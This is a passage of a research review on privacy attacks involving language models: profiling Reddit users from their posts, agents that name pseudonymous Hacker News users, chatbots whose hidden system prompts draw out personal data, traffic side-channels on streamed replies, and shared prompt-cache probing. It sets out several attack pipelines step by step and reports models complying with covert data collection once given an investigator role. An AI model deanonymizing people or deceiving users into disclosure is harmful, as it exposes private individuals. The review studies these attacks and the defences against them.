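GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The open model Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labellers did, which would be about 28 minutes instead of 112 hours.

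The 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, because the labels came from the researchers, not the Reddit users. The researchers scored only labels they were at least quite certain of, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight attributes). The test therefore covers about a quarter of the facts an attacker might ask for, and these are the ones a person could find in the text. An attacker who asks for all eight facts about everyone will also get guesses about the rest, which are probably much less reliable.

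Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used as labels the age or sex that 208 Reddit users had given in their profile tags, and removed comments that disclosed the answer directly. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the method of Staab and colleagues scored 92.1% on age and sex together, though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the person's age.

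Khan and colleagues' own method scored lower, at 84.6%, but worked for every user. It extracts people, places, habits and the links between them from each post, and records which post each item came from. These records showed that, for a typical user, the attack relied on about 3% of the posts. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only those posts, it still got 51.9% of the answers right.

### From a profile to a name

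Someone who writes under a pseudonym may not mind if a stranger learns that she is a nurse in her forties, but the danger grows if the stranger can also work out her name. A few facts can be enough to identify a person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States. Posts seldom reveal an exact birth date, but they reveal many other facts about the writer.

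Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could complete this last step. To avoid exposing people who were really hiding their identities, they used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames from the summary, and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web.

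The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6 including failed attempts, which is less than a private investigator would charge.

The researchers also tested the agent on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists, all of whom had talked about their past research, and proposed names for 11. The researchers checked these by hand and judged nine correct. The 82% precision is uncertain because there were no confirmed identities to check against.

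#### How results change with the number of candidates

An agent that searches the open web gives only one result, and it is hard to tell how much of the work the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack, which matches profiles from one set against profiles in another. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each person's posts into a short list of identifying details.
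2. A program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and finds the nearest candidates.
3. A model reads the nearest candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The attacker keeps only matches whose confidence score is above a threshold, which he sets according to how many mistakes he can accept.

One attack was tested by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 90% precision, it found about 54% of the accounts. An older method, adapted from the attack that identified people in film ratings published by Netflix, found 0.1%.

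The table shows how many people the attack found at 90% precision as the pool grew. Lermen and colleagues measured the first two rows and extrapolated the others.

| Candidate accounts | All steps | Embedding search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | about 45% | about 12% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | about 27% | 0% |

The slow decline matters because people have long relied on being one account among many to stay anonymous. Nobody has tested larger pools, though, and results are less stable at stricter precision settings. At 99% precision with 89,000 candidates, Lermen and colleagues report that the attack found 45.1% of accounts in one analysis and 33.0% in another.

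The amount a person writes also makes a large difference. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum to the same users' comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

#### When most people have no match

Every LinkedIn user in the matching test had an account in the pool. A real attacker often won't know whether the person he is looking for has one, and each search for someone who doesn't is a chance to accuse the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues express this as

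precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR),

where π is the share of people sought who have an account in the pool. For those people, TPR is how often the attack finds the right account and FMR how often it picks a wrong one. FPIR is how often it picks an account for somebody who has none.

The researchers applied the formula to Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later profile. They calculated that the attack would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to support this claim. For 90% precision, the attack could wrongly pick an account for at most about one in a million people who have no match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Finding no mistakes in that group is consistent with a true error rate as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision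 to about 1.5%.

The 67% from the first experiment probably also overstates the danger to a careful person, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link their LinkedIn page have not tried to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other users, but that seems less certain, since a vague profile may fit many people equally well. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, although memory alone would not explain why more reasoning effort improved the results.

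Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents linked individuals to their identities even without an explicit request, and more often with one. In a repeat of the Netflix test with the fewest clues, their agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. Because an agent may identify someone unprompted, its threat model should cover well-meaning analysts who ask it to summarise anonymised records.

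### Chatbots that collect personal facts

Instead of waiting for someone to post something revealing, an attacker can run a chatbot with a public purpose, such as planning holidays, and use the system prompt to secretly instruct it to draw out personal facts. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the user. The chatbot tried to learn the user's age, sex and where they lived, while the user had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might reveal more or less than the simulated users.

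Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 502 people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They built twelve chatbots by combining three open models with four system prompts. One prompt was ordinary. The "direct" prompt told the model to ask for personal information in every reply. The "user-benefits" prompt told it to help first and then ask, and the "reciprocal" prompt added sympathy, stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot and learned its real purpose afterwards.

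More than 90% of people who talked to one of the malicious chatbots disclosed personal data. In a separate comparison, only 24% did so when offered a form to fill in before the chat. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health and income.

The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected significantly more data than the reciprocal ones, although the abstract describes the reciprocal chatbots' social strategy as the most effective. Participants saw the reciprocal chatbots as less of a privacy risk than the other two kinds, trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbot, and lied to them less. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits chatbot and four to a reciprocal one.

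Much of this required no inference, because users answered the questions directly. An attacker could also ask harmless questions and infer the rest from the answers, as Staab and colleagues simulated. Both methods need few resources. Zhan and colleagues wrote only system prompts, and several public platforms let anyone publish a chatbot made this way. The study's participants were paid volunteers chatting on a university's website, so the percentages may not hold for people who download an app.

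### The guessing objection

Some correct inferences reveal nothing about the person concerned, because the attacker could have made them just by knowing which answers are common.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised an objection to attribute inference in the older sense, which means filling in a missing field of a training record. Statisticians have used imputation for decades to fill gaps in surveys from the correlations between answers. If an attacker with access to the model does no better than someone who imputes from the same background data, the model has given the attacker no advantage.

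They tested this by training a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The attacker knew every field except ethnicity for 10,000 of these patients. About 28% of them were Hispanic, and the attacker had to pick out 100 who were. He also had his own sample of similar records, and the researchers varied its size. The table shows the share of his 100 picks that were correct.

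| Attacker | 5,000 records of his own | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation plus black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation plus the weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from access to the model. With only 50 records, imputation (predicting the missing attribute from the records alone) did no better than chance, but access to the model's weights doubled the attacker's precision. Black-box access without imputation gave 28% precision, the same as picking at random.

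The weights mostly revealed how ethnicity relates to the other fields, which the attacker could use against any patient, including those whose records the developer never had. Deleting a person's record may therefore protect them less from this attack than one would expect. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed records and retrained the network, the attack remained about as serious, and training with differential privacy didn't help much either.

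These were small networks trained on tables, so the percentages don't apply to chatbots, but researchers can make the same comparison for a language model that reads posts by calculating its advantage over someone who knows only how common each answer is. GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy in inferring sex would be an advantage of about 0.93 over always guessing "man" on a forum where 70% of users are men. The simulated chatbot's 67.9% accuracy would be an advantage of only 0.36 if the users were evenly split.

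Khan and colleagues made a related comparison by giving GPT-4o the same number of randomly chosen posts by the same person. Its success rate fell from 51.9% to 7.5%, which is good evidence that the attack had found the revealing posts. But blind guessing would do far better than 7.5% on sex alone, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The figure therefore can't serve as a baseline for an attacker who always guesses.

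A second comparison is with an attacker who has the same posts but no model. Here the model's main benefit is lower cost, since human readers wrote the labels that GPT-4 matched. The lower cost still matters, because a landlord who won't pay someone to spend a day reading the old posts of every applicant for a flat might pay a few cents to have a model do it.

A correct guess can do harm even if the attacker could have made it without the model. Jayaraman and Evans accept the computer scientist Graham Cormode's point that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it helps someone infer a fact about an individual more accurately, even if that individual's data was never in the training set. If a landlord infers from a tenant's posts that she is on parole, he can refuse to renew her lease, and it doesn't matter to her how he worked it out. If he already assumed this about everyone in her neighbourhood,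 he learns nothing from the guess, though he may still treat her unfairly. A guess about an anonymous account does little harm until somebody connects the account to a person.

### Defences that researchers have tested

The obvious defence is to remove personal details before posting. Staab and colleagues tested this by running the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that detects names, places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and amounts of money, and replacing everything it found with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the five attributes the tool supports, grouped by how hard the researchers had found each fact to infer.

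| Difficulty for a human reader | Original comments | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool worked best where the writer had nearly stated the fact, and badly where the clue was a local expression or a habit, like the hook turn. The last row is weak evidence because it covers at most 20 labels, and its percentages match nine and eight correct answers out of 13.

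People could rewrite their own posts, but they would first have to notice what those posts reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge which facts a model could infer from short texts, and they did only a little better than chance. An automatic audit might help by finding the posts an attack relies on, so that a user could edit a few posts instead of all of them. When Khan and colleagues deleted the posts their attack had relied on, its success fell substantially more than when they deleted the same number at random. Editing wouldn't change copies that others have already made, such as the archive from which Staab and colleagues took their Reddit comments.

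Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify the people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well with Wikipedia articles.

Model providers could also train their models to refuse. In the 2023 test, Meta's models refused none of the profiling requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for sensitive content may have caused them. All the models that Zhan and colleagues used refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but complied once the system prompt gave them a role such as investigator or detective.

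Refusals are now more common in at least some tests. In the experiment with the scientists' transcripts, the agent refused or gave no answer for 22 of 33 people, though the results don't separate refusals from missing answers. Even a model that always refused to name a stranger might not stop the four-step attack, because the attack's steps look like ordinary summarising, searching and ranking. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting it for this reason. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and automated scraping to make collecting candidate profiles more expensive, but they did not test how much this would help.

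## What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted conversations

An attacker who infers facts from someone's writing has to obtain the writing first. A café owner can't read the encrypted messages that a tenant exchanges with her housing charity's assistant over the café's network, but he can record the packets' sizes and times, which depend partly on what the assistant tells her.

### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

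Websites and apps protect their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. The ciphers that TLS normally uses today encrypt data of any length without rounding it up, so

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

The size of an encrypted email sent in one go reveals the email's length and little else. A chat assistant reveals more because it streams its answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. An observer therefore sees a long series of sizes instead of a single total.

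Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that DeepSeek's chatbot wrapped each token in 102 bytes of fixed data. Packets of 107 and 109 bytes would therefore hold tokens of five and seven letters. These could be "sever" and "ability", the two tokens into which DeepSeek's software splits "severability". OpenAI's software splits the same word into three tokens, so an observer has to know which model is in use.

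An eavesdropper can also learn some information from timing. Many services use speculative decoding, in which the software drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model then checks them together. Predictable text passes the check in longer runs, so it tends to arrive in larger bunches.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from the lengths of their tokens, using examples of the target assistant's writing style. In tests on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, they accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

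### What the observer needs

The attacker here is passive. He could be the wifi owner, an internet provider or a government agency with access to the provider's network.

To learn what traffic about a given topic looks like, the café owner has to put many questions to the service the victim uses, record the packets for each one and train a classifier on these labelled recordings. Although he needs none of the four capabilities in the NIST taxonomy to record the victim's packets, he needs query access to interpret them. An ordinary account is enough for a public chatbot, but he might have to pose as a client to query the charity's assistant. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give the example of a curious co-worker who uses the same application as the victim.

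*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, cites the drawbacks of traffic analysis as a reason to look for another method. The observer needs a capture point on the network path and a separate trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the result is only a probability. The observer also has to choose topics in advance, since a classifier trained to detect questions about protests won't detect questions about parole.

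### One topic, 28 models

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this attack on 28 commercially hosted models. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the target question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each phrasing to each model 100 times. For ordinary traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical, which stopped the services from reusing stored work, and recorded the encrypted replies.

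The classifiers saw only the sizes and timing of the packets. McDonald and Bar Or held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the traffic of questions it had trained on. The results for the held-back phrasings suggest that the attacker has to anticipate the topic but not the exact wording. They also suggest that *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of a different traffic attack, goes too far when it claims that success in attacks of this kind depends directly on whether the prompt was in the training data.

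McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a classifier goes from catching a few of the target conversations to catching all of them. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% here. In their table, 13 of the 28 models scored 98.0% or above, although they write that 17 exceeded 98%. The seventeenth-highest score was 97.1%, and the lowest was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models.

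The attack's success came mostly from packet sizes. For Mistral's large model, sizes alone gave a score of 100.0%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%. Timing was more useful against some other services, including GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where it reached 85.4%.

### One conversation in 10,000

About half of the test conversations were on the target topic, but almost none of an internet provider's traffic would be. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report 100% precision when the classifier catches 5%, 10% or 20% of the target conversations. For three others, they report it only at 5%. Microsoft's public account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government agency or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about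 particular sensitive subjects.

The projection depends on how many ordinary conversations were in the test, and McDonald and Bar Or don't give that number. Read literally, their description of the data split puts every ordinary conversation into training or validation and none into the test. Their results allow an estimate, though. Four models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% when the classifier catches half of the targets. That fits a single false alarm among 2,343 ordinary conversations, which is 20% of 11,716:

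0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 × 1/2,343) = 10.5%.

Another four models have a projected precision of 2.3% when the classifier catches a tenth of the targets, which also matches one false alarm in 2,343. If the estimate is right, a single false alarm was enough to lower a model's projected precision from 100% to 10.5%, and the 100% figures mean only that no false alarm happened to occur.

If a test of n conversations produces no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. This is because, at a true rate of f, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. For 2,343 conversations, the bound is about 0.13%, a rate that would produce nearly 13 false alarms in 10,000 ordinary conversations. The table compares the projection with the lowest precision that the same test results allow.

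| Target conversations caught | Projected precision | Lowest precision consistent with no false alarms in 2,343 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% (20 models) | 0.4% |
| 20% | 100% (17 models) | 1.5% |
| 50% | 100% (8 models) | 3.8% |

The true precision could lie anywhere in these ranges. The researchers would have needed to test about 1.35 million ordinary conversations without a false alarm to support a claim of 90% precision with 20% of targets caught. Even if the five repeated trials had together tested all 11,716 conversations, the lower limit on precision would rise only to about 7%. Lermen and colleagues' projection to large crowds of Reddit users had the same weakness.

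Microsoft adds that the precision figures are projections and "inherently limited by the volume and diversity" of the data. The limited diversity may be the bigger problem. The Quora questions were about things like rainbows and coding bootcamps, so the test provides little evidence of how the classifier would treat a question about tax fraud or a bank's compliance rules.

McDonald and Bar Or regard their results as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do. They have some evidence for this, because the attack kept improving with more training data when they collected 121,111 recordings from one model. They also expect an observer to do better by watching the same person several times. If the false alarm rate is at its upper bound of 0.13% and the classifier catches 20% of targets, each flag multiplies the odds that the topic is money laundering by about 156. One flag then raises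 the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5%, and two independent flags raise it to about 71%. But flags on the same person may not be independent, because a compliance officer could set off the same false alarm every day.

A precision of 1.5% may also be good enough for some attackers. A police force that could investigate 65 people to find one might find the list useful, and the other 64 would come under suspicion because of the timing of their packets.

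### From the topic to the words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to recover whole conversations, including the user's question, which the streamed answer reveals only indirectly. Their attacker first uses the service as a normal customer and stores each of his own conversations with its traffic. He then attacks a victim's recording in four steps:

1. A classifier guesses the topic from the traffic.
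2. A search finds stored conversations on that topic whose traffic resembles the victim's.
3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes an answer in the style of those examples, and the software blocks any token whose length doesn't fit the victim's packets.
4. A second model guesses what question would have led to that answer. The attacker sends the guesses to the service, keeps the one whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

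The tests used medical questions and contract clauses, with ten topics in each field, so guessing would identify the topic 10% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the first step for four of the six deployments attacked.

| Deployment | Tokens in a packet | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 1 | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 1 to 3 | 93.7% | 88.7% |
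| OpenAI's API, GPT-4o | usually 2 | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on OpenAI's API | 1 | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The last two rows matter most for the housing charity. OpenAI's API groups tokens, which makes the attack harder. But when another organisation builds a chatbot on that API with a common web framework, its server sends the text to the user's browser one token at a time. The café owner watches the connection between that server and the browser, where OpenAI's protection no longer applies. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the same problem with chatbots whose AI supplier pads its traffic.

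The attack reportedly recovers 95% of victims' conversations on average, but a recovery counts as successful if the text is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts were all built from structured data in a similar form. The stored examples the attack started from already averaged 0.94 similarity in meaning to the victim's prompt and 0.86 to the answer, on a scale that runs up to 1. A reconstruction could therefore count as successful with the wrong symptoms in it, even though the symptoms are the private part of a patient's conversation. Finding the stored examples is still a real achievement, because the attack selects them by matching the victim's traffic.

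The legal answers are stronger evidence. On a letter-by-letter similarity measure where 1 means identical, the starting examples averaged 0.42. The recovered answers reached 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot and 0.86 for the chatbot built on OpenAI's API, but only 0.49 for OpenAI's API itself. The legal prompts were harder to recover, and none of the six deployments averaged above 0.47.

The 100 victim conversations in each experiment came from the same collection as the attacker's own, so he already knew what kinds of things people asked and how they phrased them. Someone who writes differently, such as a tenant typing a rambling account of her week, would be a harder target. The attacker needed little equipment. He collected 5,000 to 10,000 recordings per service and trained each topic classifier in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

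### Which model, and what kind of request

Packet patterns differ between models, so an observer has to know which model is in use to choose the right classifier. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether the traffic itself reveals the model. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, and report that a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, or 92.2% with 20 candidate models.

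The other main result concerns identifying the kind of request a user makes. They sorted the prompts into six categories, including summarising, writing code and solving maths problems, and trained a separate classifier for each model. Their abstract gives a mean accuracy of 76.7%, but their tables show 65.1% with all the traffic and 67.4% with only the model's replies. Guessing would get 16.7%. The user's messages alone gave 51.7%, because different kinds of request differ in length. The median encrypted request to summarise a text was 1,388 bytes, against about 78 for a maths problem, and padding the replies does not hide this difference.

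Three features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to the café. Each classifier chose from a fixed list of labels, and every recording belonged to one of them. Real traffic would include requests outside the six categories, and the classifier would have to assign them to one of the six anyway. The 60,000 interactions also contain only 60 different prompts. Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how much the traffic varies between runs but adds nothing about other prompts, so the uncertainty in the 67.4% is closer to that of a test with 60 cases, or about 12 percentage points either way. Finally, the researchers ran open models on their own server, without the batching and padding of a commercial service.

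Rewording also weakened the model fingerprints. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. A system prompt adds text similarly, so a classifier trained on the bare model would probably be less accurate on the charity's assistant. An observer would get better results by training it on the assistant.

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they call tools, fetch documents and consult the model repeatedly. The money-laundering test contradicts the claim in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) that traffic from an ordinary chatbot reveals little beyond the length and frequency of conversations. In Pouryousef and colleagues' experiments with teams of agents, a classifier picked the right task out of ten categories about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent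 in the team, it was still right 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. If an agent browses the web without a virtual private network (VPN), which hides destinations from the local network, the observer can also see the domain names of the sites it visits.

An active attacker can make encrypted traffic easier to interpret. *SkillWatermark* describes an attacker who embeds prompts in a skill, an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a task. These prompts make the agent's traffic encode information in patterns that an observer can recognise. The attacker no longer needs a classifier trained on every prompt he hopes to detect, but he does need the victim to use his skill.

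### Padding, batching and injected packets

A service can disguise its traffic by adding random text to each packet (padding), sending several tokens together (batching) or mixing in fake packets (injection). McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and hard to protect. A lower score in their tests means better protection.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost | Providers using it by November 2025 |
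|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data | OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Mistral, Cloudflare |
| Batching, five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps | Google, Anthropic, Alibaba |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | None named |

The padding test compared real Azure traffic with the defence on and off, while McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching and injection by altering recorded traffic. The simulated defences often did much better on other models. For one xAI model, injection cut the attack's score using packet sizes alone from 90.0% to 72.1%. Batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models tested.

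Among services that already batch tokens, larger batches did not always lower the attack's score. The attack scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 83.5% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. But its lowest score was on an Amazon model that sent only about two. McDonald and Bar Or think these providers probably batch for efficiency, not privacy, so they might change the batch size without considering an eavesdropper.

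Microsoft says the padding on Azure reduces the attack enough that it no longer considers it a practical risk. Microsoft is assessing its own product, and a fall from 97.5% to 92.9% doesn't obviously support the claim. The same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the same Azure model without padding in the main experiment, so the score can vary between experiments by more than the padding changed it. But Microsoft may well be right, because the score is also a poor guide to rare topics. In the main experiment, models that scored between 90% and 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% or less once the classifier caught a tenth of the targets, although those projections depend on a few false alarms.

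*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that packet sizes still vary when a service pads every token to the same maximum size, because speculative decoding puts different numbers of tokens into each packet. Its attack identified prompts and responses with more than 50% accuracy despite the padding. Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate would prevent this leak, but it would use much more bandwidth and add a lot of delay. McDonald and Bar Or also cite NetShaper, a system that adjusts packet sizes and timing to give a differential-privacy guarantee, but they didn't test it on a language model.

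#### Who has adopted them

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. All attack scores in the main experiment were measured before these fixes.

Whether a conversation is protected depends on the product as well as the company. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google batch and pad their traffic, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes. This was the only one of their seven deployment types with a full defence, and they didn't attack it. They also wrote in October 2025 that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare claimed to pad API traffic, but Microsoft describes a random "obfuscation" field that OpenAI adds to its streamed responses. A threat model should therefore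 record the product, the connection and the date someone last captured and checked the traffic.

The charity can't rely on its supplier's padding, because its own server sends the text on to the tenant's phone. It could pad that connection itself, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that common web frameworks don't support this without custom work. It could also turn streaming off, so the tenant waits a few seconds and gets the whole answer at once. Microsoft similarly advises users to prefer services that don't stream, to use a VPN and to avoid sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust. A VPN hides the service's address from the café owner, but the VPN company can still see it.

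Even when an answer is not streamed, an observer can measure its total length and the time it took. Microsoft describes a 2024 attack by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie that needs only the total number of tokens, which an observer can estimate from the response time. The observer can use this total to infer which language a model is translating into, or which category it assigned to a document.

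## Attacks on shared caches, system prompts and retrieved documents

A customer of the same service as the victim can attack from anywhere with an account and a few dollars of credit, whereas an eavesdropper has to get onto the network path between the victim and the service. The customer never sees the victim's traffic, but how the service handles his own requests can depend on what other people sent or on documents the operator never meant to show him.

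### How a shared cache reveals someone else's prompt

Before it writes a reply, a model has to process the whole prompt and calculate a set of intermediate results for each token, called key-value states. Many prompts begin the same way, since every message to a company's assistant follows the same system prompt. Prompt caching avoids repeating the work. As OpenAI describes it in a guide for developers, it works roughly like this:

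1. A customer sends a prompt. The service processes it and saves the key-value states for its opening, called the prefix.
2. Someone sends another prompt. The service looks for the longest saved prefix that matches the new prompt's opening exactly.
3. If it finds one, it loads the saved states and processes only the rest of the prompt.
4. If it finds none, it processes everything and saves the new prefix.

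The difference in speed between cached and uncached text is easy to measure. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a small open model on a prompt with a 2,119-token opening. The reply began after 149.6 milliseconds when the opening was new and after 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached.

If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at the opening of someone's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply means that somebody sent the same opening recently. How recently depends on how long the service keeps cache entries. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default and restarts the clock each time it is reused, according to its *Prompt caching* guide. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its newer models, and customers can pay for a minimum of 12 hours.

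Some services charge less for cached tokens and therefore report in each response how many came from the cache. Attackers can use this count instead of timing, and network delays don't affect it.

The attacker's own guess also enters the cache, so if he sends it twice, the second reply is fast whether or not the victim ever sent it. A slow reply isn't conclusive either, because the entry may have expired or the request may have gone to a different machine. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) control for these problems with four requests from two of their own accounts. Account A sends a long random text, B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends a different random text. They conclude that the accounts share a cache only if the service reports no cached tokens for the first and last requests and some for the second and third.

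### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for this timing difference in the second half of 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all their customers. At those seven, any customer could in principle have tested guesses about other customers' recent prompts.

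According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, Gu and colleagues used the same signal to infer the general architecture of one of OpenAI's embedding models. OpenAI had not published that architecture.

At least five providers made changes after the audit. Anthropic now states that different organisations never share a cache, and that each workspace within an organisation has its own cache on Anthropic's API. OpenAI also states that organisations don't share caches. These are the companies' own descriptions, but a later test that sent requests directly to OpenAI and two other providers found no sharing between accounts.

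### Gateways that pool their customers

That test was part of a study of gateways, services that pass requests on to many AI providers. Customers of OpenRouter, a large gateway, log in with an OpenRouter key, but by default OpenRouter uses its own credentials with the provider. Many unrelated customers therefore look like one organisation to the provider. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this undoes the separation between accounts, using 250 pairs of requests in each of six set-ups for each of three providers in late 2025. The table shows the results for requests from two different accounts.

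| Provider | Directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, each user with their own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing: 100% hit rate in the reported token counts | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing: clear difference in timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of requests reported cached tokens | No sharing found |

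The OpenAI result is the weakest. Fahey's rule for detecting a cache from token counts required hits in more than half of the requests, and only 12 of 250 (4.8%) were hits. But the prompts were random letters, so even a few hits are hard to explain without some sharing. The timing test alone would have missed much of the caching, since it failed to detect OpenAI's cache even when both requests came from one account and the token counts confirmed that caching worked.

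Sun and colleagues followed up in 2026 with a larger survey of OpenRouter and found that one account could read cache entries created by another for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested. Those 12 accounted for about a third of the eligible traffic. They also ran five open-source gateway programs. None gave each customer separate credentials by default, and all five exposed one customer's cache entries to another when customers shared a credential.

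Gateways can't easily keep their customers' caches separate by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, Anthropic separates caches only by organisation.

A housing charity that rents a model is in the same position as a gateway, because all its clients reach the AI company through the charity's account. A landlord who chats with the charity's assistant may therefore share a cache with his tenant, even if the AI company isolates its customers perfectly. The charity has to separate its clients itself, and OpenAI suggests that developers do this by assigning each user a separate cache key, which it says helps to prevent "cache-hit probing".

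### The attacker has to guess the prefix

A cache hit only confirms text that the attacker already sent. This is the main limit on the attack, and it protects people less when their prompts are easier to predict.

The serving program vLLM saves prefixes in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a guess gets no credit until all 16 are right. Addagada's test model knows about 152,000 tokens, which gives

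152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

possible blocks. No one can search that many. But many business prompts come from a template, and the attacker may know all of it except one field. Addagada's example is a request to show the transactions for a numbered account in a certain month.

| What the attacker wants | Guesses needed |
|---|---|
| An unknown block of free text | About 10⁸³ |
| An unknown eight-digit account number in a known template | Up to 100 million |
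| The same, knowing the branch prefix | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Whether one particular account number appears | 1 |

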